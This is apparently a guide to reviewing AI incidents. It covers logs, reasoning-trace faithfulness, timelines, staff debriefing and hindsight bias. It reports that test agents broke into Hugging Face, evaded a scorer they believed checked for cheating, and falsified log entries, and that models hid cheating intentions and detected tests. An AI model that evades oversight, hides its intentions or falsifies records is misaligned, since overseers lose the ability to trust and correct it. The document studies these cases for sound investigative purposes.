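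The record has to include the model's complete input, because a model responds to more than the user's request. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, gives an example from a safety test called AgentHarm. The test's error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. Researchers noticed this only later. Anyone who had kept only the prompts would have had a correct record of the requests but no way to discover the problem.

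A change log doesn't always show what caused an incident. Ezell and colleagues describe two contrasting cases. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in Grok's hidden instructions. A month earlier, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI knew what it had changed, but each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the company could only suggest that in combination they "may have played a part". A timeline for GPT-4o could list every change with confidence and still not establish the cause.

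Reviewers describing tool calls risk confusing what an agent was allowed to do with what it did. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a security incident involving an agent should contain. They want it to list both the tools the agent could have used and those it did use, and to record for each call whether the agent was acting under a user's identity or its own. They also distinguish the autonomy the designers intended from the autonomy the agent had during the incident. If a person approved the agent's code before it went live, the report should record that too.

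### Reasoning traces and later explanations

A reasoning trace establishes only that the model wrote certain words before it acted, though reviewers can easily treat it as a record of what the model was thinking. Researchers often test traces by adding a hint to a question. If the hint influences the answer, a faithful trace should mention it.

A model's stated reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed using a hint in only 1–20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 study by Young, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 models with public weights. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. In another 2026 study, training that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness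 by 10 to 14 points without making the answers less accurate.

These figures come from different models and methods, so a team cannot assume that any one of them measures the reliability of its own traces. *Lie to Me* (2026) argues from earlier work that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning together. One study it cites found reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, but that study used only one kind of hint.

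*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises findings that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to do the task, but that a model can also keep producing reasoning long after it has reached its answer. A trace in which an agent works out a plan over many steps and then carries it out is therefore probably better evidence than a few paragraphs before a simple reply.

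In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Agents repeatedly wrote that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, and they went to great lengths to evade it. As far as METR could establish, no such check existed. The traces are good evidence of what the agents were acting on, because their behaviour fits what they wrote, but they are not reliable evidence of how the scoring system worked.

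The timeline should therefore record "the trace contains the sentence..." and give the step, leaving "the model believed..." for the analysis. It should also note whether the developer trained the model on its traces. Ezell and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the intention, so a clean trace from such a model is weaker evidence of innocence.

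People also ask the model afterwards why it did what it did, and its answer is newly generated text. In a new session, the model has only what someone pastes in from the earlier run, so it interprets the transcript much as an outsider would. The studies above tested what models write while answering a question, and they don't report how often these later explanations are right. Until a study does, a team should treat a model's later explanation as an opinion, list it with the engineers' hunches, and test it.

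METR couldn't question the main model in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had withdrawn it. The investigators used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR worries that this made the agents' conduct look better than it was. It also overlooked a large amount of data in an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody could have read that much material in the six days available.

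Simple keyword searches can also miss relevant passages. Dubois and colleagues were puzzled by low scores on a set of security tests, read some transcripts, and saw that the agent had sometimes refused to continue. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few more refusals, but reading the transcripts revealed others worded quite differently. A search can find passages for the timeline, but a person should read each one in context before adding it. If a search finds nothing, the entry should list the search terms.

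### Missing logs and failures that don't come back

Logs are deleted on a schedule, so a team's first step after containing an incident should be to stop automatic deletion. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered some customers agreements to store nothing. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues object that the rules don't specify any fields for tool calls or for changes to an agent's memory, and that six months may be too short when an attacker tampers with a system gradually. Insurance money may soon be at stake as well, since Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend that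 insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim.

Even logs that survive can be wrong. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of its transcripts. The falsified entries were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones. A log that an agent can write to is weaker evidence than one it can't, so Pustozerova and colleagues want developers to store the full input and any changes to memory in a tamper-resistant form.

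Another organisation's records may be the only way to find out what happened. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, heard that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then learned that its own agents were behind the attack.

Times need particular care because the clocks on machines running in parallel may differ, which can make a cause appear to come after its effect. METR's transcripts gave approximate start and end times but none for the actions in between. The investigators reconstructed the missing times and compared their results with exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. A timeline should show whether each time was recorded, reconstructed or remembered.

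METR also estimated how much was missing. It took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board, looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one, and concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, an estimate of 90% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. Any team with two overlapping records can use this method, but it can't detect activity that neither record covers. METR knew of some such activity, because agents had also communicated in other places.

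Gaps in the logs affect how a team should word a negative finding. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that data may still have left the system even if the reviewed logs show no bulk extraction. The entry should name the logs reviewed, the period they cover and their known gaps, and claim only what those logs show.

Some failures never recur when staff try to reproduce them. Agents put together tools, data and other agents as they go, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed in testing. Rebuilding them takes the same model version, settings and software environment, and the state of every tool at the time. Even then, chance plays a part. If a failure happens in a share *p* of runs, the probability that *n* independent runs all go well is

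(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A failure that happens in one run out of 20 has about a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 attempts. The team needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. So "we could not reproduce it" is an opinion about the failure unless the team includes the numbers. The timeline should say how many times the team tried, with which version and settings, and what happened. Being unable to reproduce a failure is not a reason to strike out a user's report, as the complaints about Claude Code showed.

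### Two working models for the timeline

Secheresse and Nonglaton (2019), in *The “Timeline Debriefing Tool”*, describe a method from a French hospital's simulation centre, where staff practise emergencies on simulated patients. The person leading the debriefing draws an arrow at the right edge of a whiteboard and asks what state the patient was in at the end. A bar at the left edge marks the beginning. The participants come up and fill in everything that happened in between, however trivial it seems. They may write only facts, and the leader steers them away from analysis. Colleagues who watched can add what they saw. After that, the leader adds exact times in a different colour, such as 4.28 minutes for the first electric shock. The analysis begins once everyone agrees that the timeline is right. Building the timeline takes about a quarter of the session.

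The second colour is worth copying because it visibly separates what people remember from what a machine measured. Other parts suit training better than investigation. The group builds the timeline together, which risks memory conformity unless people have written their accounts first. The group also starts from the outcome. Secheresse and Nonglaton welcome remarks at the board such as "we should have done it sooner" as a sign that the person has begun to learn. In an incident review, that remark belongs on the other list because it is an evaluation.

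Aviation has a more formal model. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, maintained by the UN aviation agency ICAO, divides the final report on an accident into four parts: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The factual part has standard headings, including the history of the flight, weather, communications and flight recorders, which make omissions easier to notice. The analysis is supposed to use only information from the factual part. A reader who knows nothing about aircraft can check this by looking for facts that first appear in the analysis.

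Nobody seems to have tested whether either format makes reports more accurate. Secheresse and Nonglaton acknowledge the lack of empirical evidence and rely on two years of use and good feedback. Aviation's safety record can't show whether Annex 13's format improves accuracy, because the industry also has flight recorders, independent investigators and strict regulation. MacLean and Schael's experiment indirectly supports both formats, as it suggests that people sort facts better before they have judged anything.

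An AI team could combine the two models as follows:

1. Split every account into single statements, and label each with its source.
2. Have two people who haven't seen the background on suspected causes mark each statement as an observation or an opinion, separately. They then discuss the ones they disagree about.
3. Mark hearsay. CSRA's *Check Yourself!*, a guide to incident interviews from a construction safety research group at the University of Colorado, warns that "always breaks the rules" is no evidence that someone broke them this time.
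4. Put the observations in order of time, with people's memories in one colour and machine records in another.
5. Where a memory and a log conflict, keep both. The log may have the wrong clock, or the person may be thinking of a different event.
6. Add an entry for each known gap.
7. Show the timeline to everyone who contributed, then freeze it. New facts can still go in later, with a date and a reason.

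METR has proposed a similar division for serious AI incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and treat root causes in training as a separate area. But one of the factual questions is whether the agent took active steps to deceive people, and investigators can't answer it from logs until someone decides what counts as deception.

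### Five loaded sentences, rewritten

The Hugging Face incident is good practice material. OpenAI's technical report describes its cybersecurity test environment as "secure" in a heading in the background section, and a later heading says that agents got out of it through a previously unknown vulnerability. The first sentence in the table paraphrases that heading. The other four are typical of what people say in review meetings.

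A confidence level of "high" means that independent records agree, or that the entry reports the content of a record nobody disputes. "Medium" means the entry relies on one good source or a careful estimate. "Low" means it relies on one person's memory or an inference from incomplete records.

| Loaded sentence | Observation | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests ran in a secure environment. | OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages between 8 and 13 July. | Message-board records and transcripts, examined by METR | High that they communicated, medium for the number |
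| The agents wanted to steal the answers. | Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. Agents wrote about finding out how the scorer worked. | Transcripts and messages | Medium for the number, high for what they wrote |
| The agents knew that a scorer would read their transcripts. | Agents wrote that a scorer would do this. OpenAI's set-up included no such check. | Reasoning traces for the first part, METR's understanding of the set-up for the second | High for what they wrote, medium for the set-up |
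| The agents covered their tracks. | About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries. METR found no case in which an agent managed to alter its earlier transcript. | Automated search of the transcripts, with some checks by hand | High that falsified entries exist, low that there were no others |
| Restarting the tests was reckless. | Agents' traffic caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, replaced the affected system on 6 July and approved a restart on 7 July. | OpenAI's statements to METR | Medium, because one party supplied the dates |

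The rewritten versions are longer and duller, and people will complain. But they leave the team with a question someone can investigate, whereas "wanted to steal the answers" invites a debate about the agents' character. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked. This is well supported, but it is still an interpretation, so it goes into the analysis. "Reckless" may also turn out to be fair, depending on the decision-time record for 7 July.

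### The objection that no description is neutral

A critic could accept every entry in the table's right-hand columns and still object that the last row starts on 4 July. OpenAI set the period for METR's investigation at 26 June to 13 July, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. A timeline that starts in May makes the attack look like the result of a missed warning, while one that starts on 7 July makes it look like a surprise. Both could be correct in every line, and the choice of dates matters even if OpenAI didn't pick them to look good.

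Wording raises the same problem. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what machines record and what people need to know. A log may record that a user clicked on a certain region of a web page. For the report to be useful, somebody has to translate that into "the user clicked the approve button". They also suggest that an incident between people and agents may have no single true account, only different "realities".

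Selecting and wording facts takes judgement, as the critic says, but separating observations from opinions is still worthwhile because some descriptions are more open to correction than others. A user and an engineer may experience the same deletion very differently, but whether the files are gone doesn't depend on their experience. If two reviewers disagree about whether OpenAI replaced its system on 6 July, one of them can produce a record, whereas no record alone will settle a disagreement about the word "reckless".

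A protocol can also make these choices visible and harder to slant. The team should fix the period and the headings before anyone proposes a cause, and record who chose them. A reasonable default is to start the period at the first recorded instance of the same behaviour, which in OpenAI's case would be May at the latest. Each translated entry should link to the raw event so that a reader can compare the two.

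Random sampling helps reviewers select evidence. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading both randomly chosen transcripts and those that look interesting, and taking extra samples of rare but serious cases. A random sample can turn up events that nobody's theory would have led them to look for. For an important incident, two people can each build a timeline independently from the same records. Entries that appear in only one timeline show how much the selection depends on who makes it.

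Anyone involved, including the customer or company harmed, should be able to add observations they think are missing. People can dispute an observation in a note, but nobody should be able to delete one. For published reports, Pustozerova and colleagues would replace narrative text with broad categories to protect privacy. That may be sensible for a public database, but a category such as "human error" is already a judgment, so the team's own timeline should keep the original sentences.

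Blameless reviews can also be biased. CSRA's guide treats a determined effort to avoid blame as a source of bias, just like a determined effort to assign it, because interviewers start to skip questions about people and procedures. A timeline that records every software action to the second but not who approved the release omits facts the team will need. The timeline can identify that person by role instead of name.

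## Asking about feelings: purpose, order and risks

After the team freezes the timeline, the next stage in Gibbs's model is to ask people for their reactions and feelings. Whether to keep this stage depends on how the team plans to use the answers. Many engineers would happily skip it, and it seems the easiest stage to drop from a review meant to establish facts.

A company may ask how people felt in order to support them, since someone whose change deleted customers' files may be sleeping badly. Gibbs has the group air feelings and then, in the words of his sample script, "leave those behind", so that they don't interrupt the planning. A reviewer may also ask in order to learn what people noticed, expected, feared or felt pressed to do as the incident developed.

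Emotional support could improve a report only indirectly. *Emotions in simulation-based education* summarises research in which people under stress were worse at recalling what they knew, so a calmer engineer might give a fuller account. Nobody seems to have tested this in an incident review.

Anger or guilt may plausibly shape people's explanations, so reducing these feelings could help, but there is little evidence that talking about them does reduce them. In the experiments in *Tell me all about it*, people who put an emotional memory into words rated it as less emotional than people who only imagined it, but the two groups' moods afterwards were much the same.

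Asking what people noticed or feared can directly add facts to a report. For example, "I was worried about the refund tool on Wednesday" is a factual claim that a message sent that day may confirm. Including it makes the report more complete and shows reviewers some of what people knew before they made a decision.

Gibbs's debriefing question, "What were your reactions and feelings?", does not separate what people felt during the event from what they feel in the meeting. Other questions in his book refer specifically to the time of the event. In an exercise where learners interview each other, he lists "What were you thinking/feeling at that point?" under description, beside "What exactly happened?". His questions for people watching a video of themselves are also about the moment on the screen, including what the person wanted to happen, what stopped them, and whether there was any risk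 for them.

These questions suit an incident review better than the feelings stage does. If an engineer was worried at 14:10, that worry is part of the incident. How the same engineer feels a week later matters for their welfare, but reviewers learn little about the incident from it.

### What talking about feelings does to later accounts

In *How Eyewitnesses Talk about Events*, Marsh, Tversky and Hutson (2005) showed 75 people seven minutes of murder scenes from a gangster film. A third of them then recorded a video describing what had happened, a third recorded one about how the film had made them feel, and a third did something unrelated. Everyone took a series of memory tests 25 minutes later.

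The people who had talked about their emotions made a greater proportion of major errors when they wrote down what they remembered of the film. The differences shrank when the researchers asked specific questions, and all three groups described the killers about equally well. The people who had talked about their emotions also remembered those emotions better. So if a reviewer wants to know what people felt at the time, asking them early may help preserve that memory.

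The recordings also show how easily talk about feelings turns into explanation. Words about causes made up more than twice as large a share of speech from people describing their emotions as from people describing the events. Gibbs tells groups not to analyse their feelings at this stage, and a facilitator will probably need to repeat that instruction.

In *Does Talking About Emotions Influence Eyewitness Memory?*, Soleti, Curci and colleagues (2012) ran the experiment in groups of six. Their 126 participants watched a short film of a quarrel and wrote individual accounts. Some groups then discussed the facts for up to five minutes, some discussed their emotions, and some did an unrelated task. Everyone then wrote a second account. The researchers checked both accounts against a list of 24 details, which measures completeness, although they call it accuracy.

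| Activity between the two accounts | Details in first account | Details in second account |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed facts | 57% | 59% |
| Discussed emotions | 61% | 55% |
| Unrelated task | 59% | 58% |

People who discussed their emotions lost between one and two details each. The effect may be weaker than it looks. These groups happened to start with the highest score, so part of the fall could be chance. The analysis also treated the 126 participants as independent, although they had talked in 21 groups.

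The emotional groups in this experiment followed Gibbs's first two stages in order, description and then feelings. The accounts they wrote afterwards were poorer, but they had already written their first accounts. A review that has locked its accounts and frozen its timeline should therefore lose nothing by asking about feelings next, provided nobody then rewrites the description.

A debriefing should still ask people about their feelings one at a time. In Paterson's experiment, pairs who discussed only their emotions took almost nothing from each other's accounts, but a later experiment by Soleti and colleagues (2016) found memory conformity after every kind of discussion tested, including discussion of emotions. In the later experiment, people who had discussed the facts or talked freely also recalled more new items afterwards than a control group did, but people who had discussed their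 emotions did not.

### Whether upset people are worse witnesses

Research gives reviewers little reason to discount an account because its author is visibly upset. Głomb (2021), in *How to improve eyewitness testimony research*, finds that about equal numbers of studies show better and worse memory for emotional events than for neutral ones. The results conflict partly because researchers often treat fear and anger as a single "negative emotion", although an angry person may stare at something that a frightened person looks away from. Results also depend on how researchers test memory and whether they ask about central or background details.

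An upset witness might also be easier to mislead. In *Distress reactions and susceptibility to misinformation for an analogue trauma event*, Sharma, Spearing and colleagues (2024) showed 243 people a film of a fatal car crash and asked how distressed they were. The participants then listened to a summary that repeated six details correctly, got six wrong and left six out. They took memory tests straight away, and 199 took them again a week later.

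The false details in the summary misled people. When people answered in their own words, the odds of a correct answer were more than twice as high for details the summary left out as for details it misstated. But the gap in accuracy between correctly repeated details and false ones was smaller among more distressed people, mainly because they did worse on the correctly repeated details. They were also better at identifying where a false detail had come from.

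Distressed participants were no more open to false suggestions, but they seem to have gained less from accurate reminders. The differences were small, and Sharma and colleagues measured distress but didn't vary it experimentally, so something else about the distressed participants could explain them. A team should check an upset engineer's account against the records, as it would anyone else's, and shouldn't assume that showing them the correct timeline will correct their memory.

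Upsetting news about the outcome may itself make people's memory of an incident somewhat less accurate. Demaree, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Video, text, and memory*, had 649 students watch videos of two ordinary disputes, one in a hired car and one at a council meeting. Each video came with a text about what had happened afterwards, either fairly neutral or very grim, such as one person murdering the other. Students recognised 50% of the visual details when the text was grim and 55% when it was neutral. With the grim text, they were also slightly more confident in their memory of the car dispute.

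The grim text always accompanied the second video, so tiredness or confusion with the first video may explain some of the gap. Still, the result is another reason to collect staff accounts before telling staff what happened to a harmed user.

### Facts first or reactions first

Gibbs and others ask for facts before feelings, but many trained facilitators ask about feelings first. Hospitals and nursing schools are probably the biggest users of debriefing, and they hold a debriefing after each simulated emergency. *Trends and Innovations of Simulation for Twenty First Century Medical Education* lists several debriefing models, some of which open with reactions and others with description.

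| Method | Order | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs's structured debriefing | Description, feelings, evaluation, analysis, conclusions, plans | Learning from an experience |
| Reactions-first simulation debriefing | Reactions, analysis, summary | Clinical training |
| "Diamond" simulation debriefing | Description, analysis, application | Clinical training |
| Critical Incident Stress Debriefing | Facts, thoughts, reactions, then symptoms and advice | Preventing post-traumatic stress |

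No published experiment appears to have changed only the order of such stages and then checked the accuracy of people's accounts. *Impact of simulation debriefing structure on knowledge and skill acquisition* comes closest. Two groups of critical care nursing students each used a different debriefing structure for three scenarios, then swapped structures for three more. But the structures differed in more than order, and the researchers measured what the students learned, not how accurately they described events. Any preference for one order therefore has to rest on argument and indirect evidence from memory experiments.

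The case for starting with reactions is that people who have just come out of an emergency can't concentrate on facts until they have expressed their feelings. That makes sense in a simulation centre, where the debriefing starts within minutes and the facilitator has watched the whole scenario. But incident reviewers don't know what happened, and staff have usually had a day or two to calm down before the review.

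Debriefs that open with reactions also tend to bring in evaluation early. In *Cardiac Arrest*, a report on a hospital training exercise, the opening phase was about participants' initial reactions, and the facilitator asked what they felt had gone well and what could have been better, which Gibbs would call evaluation. Starting with description doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Simulation as a pedagogical learning method for critical paediatric nursing*, teachers used the diamond method, and students went straight from saying what they had done to considering whether they should have done anything differently.

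A review of an AI incident should start with the facts. Starting there makes observations easier to sort from opinions and protects the description from the effects that Soleti and colleagues found. Critical Incident Stress Debriefing also has a separate step for thoughts, which Gibbs's method lacks. This step is useful because an engineer who doesn't want to discuss feelings at work may be willing to say what they thought would happen next.

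### Trials of debriefing after trauma

Military debriefing began as a way of finding facts. Kaplan, Iancu and Bodner (2001), in *A Review of Psychological Debriefing After Extreme Stress*, trace it to S. L. A. Marshall, the chief combat historian of the American armed forces in the Second World War. Marshall gathered the survivors of an action soon after it ended and had them recount it together. They often found that they had experienced the same events very differently. He did not try to treat them, but the sessions seemed to do them good, and military psychiatrists later developed group debriefing as a form of help.

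In the 1980s Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter, developed Critical Incident Stress Debriefing for teams of emergency workers. A mental health professional and a trained colleague lead a session of one to three hours, usually one to three days after the event. Other practitioners then shortened it for individual victims of accidents, burns and crime, and most of the controversy is about these shorter versions.

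The most worrying results come from *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*. Researchers in Oxford randomly assigned 106 people in hospital after road accidents to either a debriefing of about an hour or no debriefing. The session went through the accident in detail and encouraged patients to express their emotions. Three years later, the researchers reached 61 of the patients, 30 who had been debriefed and 31 who had not.

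The debriefed patients reported more psychiatric symptoms, pain, money problems and difficulty in everyday life than the others. Six of the 30 debriefed patients described major chronic health problems, compared with one of the 31 others. Among patients who had been badly troubled by intrusive memories and avoidance at the start, only those who were not debriefed recovered, but this group included just 17 people.

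The debriefing group also had worse arm and leg injuries. When the researchers allowed for this, the differences in pain and everyday functioning remained, but the difference in psychiatric symptoms became borderline. *Is it time to resurrect post-trauma psychological debriefing for emergency responders* (Jarrett, 2012) reports further objections from three practitioners. By their count, three of the 15 trials behind the official advice against debriefing found a benefit, nine found no effect and two found harm. They argue that the sessions in the two trials that found harm came too early, lasted only 44 minutes on average and had poorly trained leaders.

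Studies of people traumatised at work are closer to an engineer's situation. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* (Stileman and Jones, 2023) combined 21 of them, covering 3,744 people. In the studies with a comparison group, debriefed people averaged 0.11 standard deviations fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.28 fewer to 0.07 more, so the true effect could easily be zero. The five sets of results without a usable comparison group showed a much larger improvement of 1.78 standard deviations. Most people recover with time, so a company that surveys its staff only before and after a debriefing will probably credit the debriefing for their recovery.

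A few trials followed Mitchell's design more closely or involved people under heavy strain. *Peer Support and Crisis-Focused Psychological Interventions Designed to Mitigate Post-Traumatic Stress Injuries* describes Tuckey and Scott's randomised trial of his group method, which found no significant difference in stress symptoms. *Social Support Interventions and Post‐Trauma Psychopathology in High‐Risk Professionals* reports small benefits in two randomised trials with highly stressed soldiers. The evidence suggests that one group session does little for most people, and that a one-hour individual session may harm a badly shaken accident victim.

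This evidence applies only loosely to engineers after an AI failure. Most have been in no danger and are more likely to feel tired, embarrassed or guilty than traumatised. The trials also measured symptoms, so they can't show whether debriefing affects a report's accuracy. They are most relevant to staff who have, for example, read a user's last conversations before a suicide or spent days sorting through violent material. These people need practical help straight away and a qualified person to check on them over the following weeks, as the Oxford researchers also recommend.

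The main lesson is to keep the review from becoming amateur therapy. A facilitator shouldn't press people to describe the worst moment or promise that talking will make them feel better, and a company shouldn't make the conversation compulsory. Kaplan and colleagues warn that people forced into debriefing may resent it and take part only passively, and that the practice can lead to normal reactions being treated as medical problems.

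### A private conversation about the timeline

The reviewer's reason for asking about feelings is the strongest of the three, and it doesn't require a group. After the team freezes the timeline, the facilitator can offer each person a private conversation of about 20 minutes, or the same questions in writing. Nobody has to accept, and the facilitator shouldn't tell managers who declined. Before starting, the facilitator explains who will see the notes and what cannot stay confidential, such as a continuing danger to users.

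The two of them then go along the timeline together. The person picks the points at which they were involved, and at each one the facilitator asks some of these questions:

- What did you notice, and did any of it seem odd?
- What did you think would happen next?
- Was anything worrying you? What exactly?
- Did you feel under pressure to do something, or to leave something alone?
- Whom did you tell? If nobody, whom could you have told?
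- Is there a message or note from that day that shows this?

The facilitator should choose a few other points too, including ones that turned out not to matter. Otherwise only the worries that came true will come up, and everyone will seem to have foreseen the failure. The facilitator should also note separately how the person feels now. Those notes are for arranging support, if the person wants it, and the reviewers don't see them.

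The team also needs a rule for what leaves the room:

A statement should go into the report only if it concerns a particular point before or during the incident, it bears on what someone knew or could do, and the speaker has agreed to the wording. If a record confirms the fact behind a feeling, the report should state the fact. Otherwise, the statement should be labelled as a later recollection.

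If someone refuses permission, perhaps because they fear blame or a lawsuit, the facilitator can still look for the same fact in a document, as long as this doesn't expose the person. In a team of four, calling someone "an engineer" may not hide who they are, so the facilitator should explain this risk before asking for permission.

If people share their feelings privately, they may never learn that colleagues had the same worry. Seelandt, Walker and Kolbe (2021), in *“A debriefer must be neutral” and other debriefing myths*, interviewed 37 clinicians, researchers and other specialists about debriefing after real medical events. Emotions made up 9.4% of their answers about what people discuss, while emotions and perceptions made up 18.5% of their answers about what people should discuss. Some teams want more of this conversation, and they can have it after the report is finished. During the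 review, the facilitator can tell the group that several people separately raised the same concern, without naming them, if everyone who raised it agrees.

### An engineer's unease before a release

Suppose a company gives its customer-service agent the power to issue refunds. On Tuesday, the company finishes a test of 200 conversations. The agent issued a refund that nobody requested in three of them (1.5%), which is below the company's 2% limit, so the test passes. The company releases the feature on Thursday, and by Saturday the agent is refunding people who only asked about the refund policy.

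In her private conversation, the engineer who ran the test says she had "a bad feeling about it". The facilitator asks her to find on the timeline when she had that feeling. She points to Wednesday at about 11:00, when she was reading the three failures. In each one, the customer had asked how refunds worked, and the agent had treated the question as a request. She expected real customers to ask that question far more often than it came up in the test.

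The facilitator asks who she told. She had messaged a colleague, who replied with a thumbs-up. The release form had room only for "pass" or "fail", and the incident channel was for failures in live products. The release manager was on leave, and she didn't know who was standing in. The facilitator then checks what she has said.

| What the engineer said | How the facilitator checked it | What goes into the report |
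|---|---|---|
| "I had a bad feeling about it." | No record can confirm a feeling | Nothing |
| All three failures followed the same pattern. | Read the test transcripts | In all three, the customer asked how refunds worked and the agent issued one. |
| She told a colleague. | Found the message | At 11:20 on Wednesday, the engineer wrote to a colleague that the three results looked odd but were "probably fine". |
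| There was nobody to tell. | Read the release form, channel rules and staff calendar, and separately asked two other test engineers whom they would have told | The release procedure had no route for raising a concern about a test that had passed. Neither of the other engineers could name one. |
| "I've felt terrible since Saturday." | Did not check it | Nothing. The facilitator tells her how to reach the company's counselling service. |

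A timeline built from machine records would not have included the missing route, because those records show only a test that passed and a release that followed. The engineer might also have left it out of her first account, since from her point of view nothing happened on Wednesday.

Her message also said "probably fine", which is milder than the "bad feeling" she recalled, so the report should quote the message and leave open how worried she was. The analysis should cover whether anyone would have delayed the release if she had known whom to tell.

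## Judging decisions after the causes are understood

Once a team has frozen its timeline and asked people what they noticed and feared, it should work out the causes of the incident before saying what was good and bad about the experience. Gibbs puts that evaluation before the causes. Everyone in the meeting knows the outcome, which can distort their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an outcome look more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias leads people to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. The two can occur separately. For example, someone may accept that an operation carried an 8% risk of death and still think less of the surgeon because the patient died.

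### What people think they would have predicted

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a medical journal's reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the founding experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. For four other groups, the passage ended with a sentence saying which outcome had occurred. That sentence was false for three of the four groups.

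Students who had read only the passage gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who had also read that the British won gave it 57%. Reading that the Gurkhas won raised the average estimate for that outcome from 21% to 38%. In all 24 such comparisons across the events and groups, readers who were told an outcome gave it a higher chance than those who were not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

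The outcome also changed which details seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this detail at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, incident reviewers can come to see an ordinary message from the week before a release as a warning that everyone missed.

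Fischhoff then asked new participants to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still rated its likelihood 9.2 points higher than people who didn't know it. When others had to guess the answers of students who hadn't heard the outcome, the gap was 8.7 points. He also describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. An engineer who says after a failure that she "put it at one in three" may sincerely misremember her estimate, so a team should look for what she wrote at the time.

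Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. In 2021, Chen and colleagues found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. The other failure may not be independent of this one, since it also examined depressive symptoms and reports its result in nearly the same words. Hundreds of other papers deal with hindsight bias, so the evidence that it exists doesn't depend on this one design. But its size evidently varies, so a team can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount, such as ten points.

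### The same decision with a different ending

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to judge a series of medical decisions. In one, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, the students rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success.

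The students had all the relevant information the physician had, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of the choice from its outcome. Baron and Hershey asked eight of them afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

A later experiment used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, so nobody could suspect the decision-maker of failing to investigate. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his thinking at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

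Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. This gap is larger than in the original study, in which students saw both endings and some repeated their earlier answer. Most of the online participants thought the outcome should count, but even the 44 who thought it shouldn't gave higher average ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

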